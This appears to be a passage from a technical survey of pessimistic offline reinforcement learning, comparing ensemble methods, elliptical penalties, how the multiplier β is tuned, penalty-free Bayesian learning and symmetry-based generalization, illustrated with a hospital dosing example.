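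The three ensemble versions differed by only two lines of code, but the choice of target greatly affected their scores. On D4RL's ant-maze tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze, both shared-target versions failed completely. With 64 networks, the version with independent targets, called MSG, scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two largest mazes. Implicit Q-learning, a strong method that avoids evaluating actions outside the data, had scored 39.6 and 47.5.

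### Features fitted to the same data

PEVI's proof requires the backup of V̂ₕ₊₁ to be linear in φ. Training a network makes its last-layer features good at representing the network's own final estimates, but does not make the backups of other functions linear in those features. Wang and colleagues had this problem in their experiments even though their features came from separate, online data.

Using the same data to learn the features and fit the regression also invalidates the self-normalised bound, which requires the noise to have mean zero given the features. Suppose 100 records have a true mean reward of zero and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A flexible network could learn a single feature that is +1 where the recorded reward is positive and −1 where it is negative. With λ = 1, ridge regression gives this feature a weight of 0.79σ, although the correct weight is zero. The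 error is 7.9σ times the elliptical norm, while the bound allows 3.3σ times the norm at 95% confidence. With 10,000 records, these multiples are 80σ and 3.9σ.

A proof could make the bound hold for every feature map the network might learn, as PEVI's proof does for every possible value function. But the logarithm of the cover's size would then typically grow with the number of network weights instead of d. For a network with a million weights, this would contribute a factor of roughly 1,000 to β.

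Training the features on half of the trajectories and running the regressions on the other half would restore the noise condition, but it would leave less data for each step and would not make the backups linear.

Learned features can also hide missing data. If a network is trained only on patients who received no drug or the half dose, its training loss does not prevent it from mapping the full dose to almost the same features as the half dose. In the hospital example, the elliptical norm for the full dose would then be about 0.19 instead of 0.38.

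Separate networks offer some protection because they learn separate features. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles that share one network up to the last layer, an approach closely related to the last-layer penalty. On the ant-maze tasks, these ensembles failed for most settings. Separate networks are more reliable but slower to train. With 64 members, they trained at 11% of the speed of a single network, compared with 88% for the shared network.

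### Tuning β without trials

The multiplier in PEVI's theorem is far too large to use, so practitioners tune β instead. For MSG, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried subtracting 4 or 8 standard deviations, each with four strengths of an additional penalty on actions outside the data. They ran each resulting policy in the simulator and reported the best combination for each task. A hospital could not do this without treating patients under all eight policies. Picking the highest score also introduces the kind of selection error that pessimism is meant to prevent. If all eight settings were equally good and their scores were independent, the best observed score would exceed its true value by about 1.4 standard errors on average.

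In supervised learning, held-out data solve this problem. Jiang and Xie point out that any fixed classifier's error rate on held-out examples is close to its true error rate. With 1,000 examples, the two differ by at most 0.043 with 95% probability. No equally general method exists for estimating a policy's return over many steps. Importance sampling can need exponentially more data as the horizon grows, and fitted-Q evaluation relies on the features whose reliability is in doubt. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the accuracy of fitted-Q evaluation also depended heavily on λ, which would also need tuning.

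One-step problems are an exception. If the records include the probability of each logged action and every relevant action has a reasonable chance of appearing, importance sampling on held-out records can compare values of β.

The hospital example shows why the learner's own value estimates cannot replace such a test. With λ = 1, PEVI chooses the optimal treatment for any β between about 0.01 and 8.7. If β is smaller, the learned policy is to wait and give the full dose, and if β is larger, every estimated value is zero. But the estimated value of the learned policy is highest at β = 0, so choosing β to maximize that estimate would select the worst treatment.

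Some uses of the elliptical norm need no β. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* considers a dataset without rewards and a limited budget for labelling transitions. If Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the state-action pairs that matter, labelling a transition with features φ reduces the average squared norm by

‖Σ^(1/2)Λ⁻¹φ‖²/(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

With Λ = diag(101, 5) and both axes equally important, one more label on axis 2 helps about 340 times as much as one on axis 1. The multiplier does not affect this ranking. The method has to approximate which state-action pairs an optimal policy would visit, because those are the pairs that matter. The formula still assumes that the features are right.

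### Too much and too little pessimism

The experiments on PBRL show both kinds of failure. When Bai and colleagues gave every invented record a target of zero, the networks' smoothness also pulled down the values of recorded actions, and performance got worse. Without the invented records, values outside the data were unreliable. Ridge regularisation, which is enough in the linear theory, did not control them, and neither did two other forms of regularisation.

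PBRL worked best when the penalty on the next state's value was between 0.0001 and 0.01 standard deviations. This penalty is so small that most of the pessimism must have come from the invented records and from the policy update, which uses the lowest prediction in the ensemble. A tuned multiplier therefore means little outside its own algorithm, and PBRL's 0.01 can't be compared directly with MSG's 4 or 8, even though both multiply a standard deviation.

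The right size for the penalty also depends on the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensembles needed an additional penalty on datasets of only expert behaviour. In their view, networks trained only on expert actions cannot predict how bad other actions are. On the ant-maze tasks, too much additional penalty was worse than none, except with a single network.

### Learning without a penalty

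A learner can also average over the environments that fit the data instead of preparing for the worst one. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-armed bandit and 100 pulls after deployment. The data cover only arm 0, which gives a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty, a learner always pulls arm 0, however good arm 1 is. The paper's Bayesian learner tries arm 1 for a while and then keeps the better arm.

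Suppose arm 1's mean is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A learner that had to commit to one arm in advance would have an expected reward of 0.5 per pull with either arm. A learner that could find the better arm immediately would have an expected reward of 0.625, so the whole gain comes from adapting after deployment. PEVI does not learn from new outcomes, which makes the comparison with it less direct. In a hospital, adapting would mean trying an unrecorded treatment on patients.

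For larger problems, the NEUBAY algorithm trains an ensemble of models of the environment and learns from simulated trajectories. It does not penalise uncertain actions, so overestimated values are a serious risk. Long simulations reduce that risk because the target after n simulated steps is the sum of n discounted rewards and γⁿ times an estimated value. With γ = 0.99, the weight on the estimated value falls from 0.95 after 5 steps to 0.006 after 512. The rewards come from a learned model and may also be wrong, so NEUBAY stops a simulation when the models disagree too much.

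NEUBAY typically simulated 64 to 512 steps, while versions with short simulations failed because they severely overestimated values. Over 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and achieved the best result yet on seven. On the more realistic tasks, Ni and colleagues found it strongest when the data came from poor policies, or from moderately good ones with moderate coverage. These results show that a learner can do well without subtracting a penalty, although NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to determine how far it relies on its models.

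### Symmetry and the amount of pessimism

*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studies how pessimism affects performance in situations that are absent from the data but related by a symmetry to situations in it. The test problem is a simulated two-joint arm that reaches for a target at the centre of a circle. The arm's base sits at one of four points on the circle during training and can be anywhere on the circle during testing. The symmetry is rotation, because rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best.

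They trained networks to reproduce pessimistic values they had constructed themselves, which separates the effect of pessimism from the effect of learning values from data. Symmetric values were the same in all four training positions, and asymmetric values differed between them. The table shows test returns averaged over 50 runs. The best possible return is about 1.

| Largest amount subtracted | Symmetric values | Asymmetric values |
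|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

With symmetric values, even subtracting ten times the best return did no harm. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an infinitely wide network chooses optimally in the test situations if the pessimistic values are symmetric and the best action's value stays far enough above the others in the training situations. This holds however large the subtraction is. They also construct problems where a mildly pessimistic but asymmetric value function is certain to do worse than an extremely pessimistic symmetric one.

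An elliptical penalty can differ between states that are equivalent by symmetry. Suppose two mirror-image states have separate indicator features, with 400 records of one and 4 of the other. With λ = β = 1, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.45, although the states have the same value. If φ gives both states the same features, it pools their records and both penalties are 0.05. The choice of features can therefore matter more than the choice of β.

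For neural networks, one remedy is to add rotated copies of the data. Another is to train the policy to give the same output for a state and its rotated copy. In tests with implicit Q-learning on data from a single starting position, average return on suboptimal data was 0.32 without either remedy, 0.61 with rotated copies and 0.85 with the policy trained to give the same output. On expert data, both remedies raised it from 0.49 to above 0.9.

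The theorem assumes that the pessimistic values already rank the best action first in training, so it does not show that excessive pessimism is harmless in general. A penalty that makes a learner always choose the only recorded arm violates that assumption whenever the other arm is better. The experiments cover only one environment, whose exact symmetry the researchers knew in advance. A hospital would rarely know of such a symmetry between patients.
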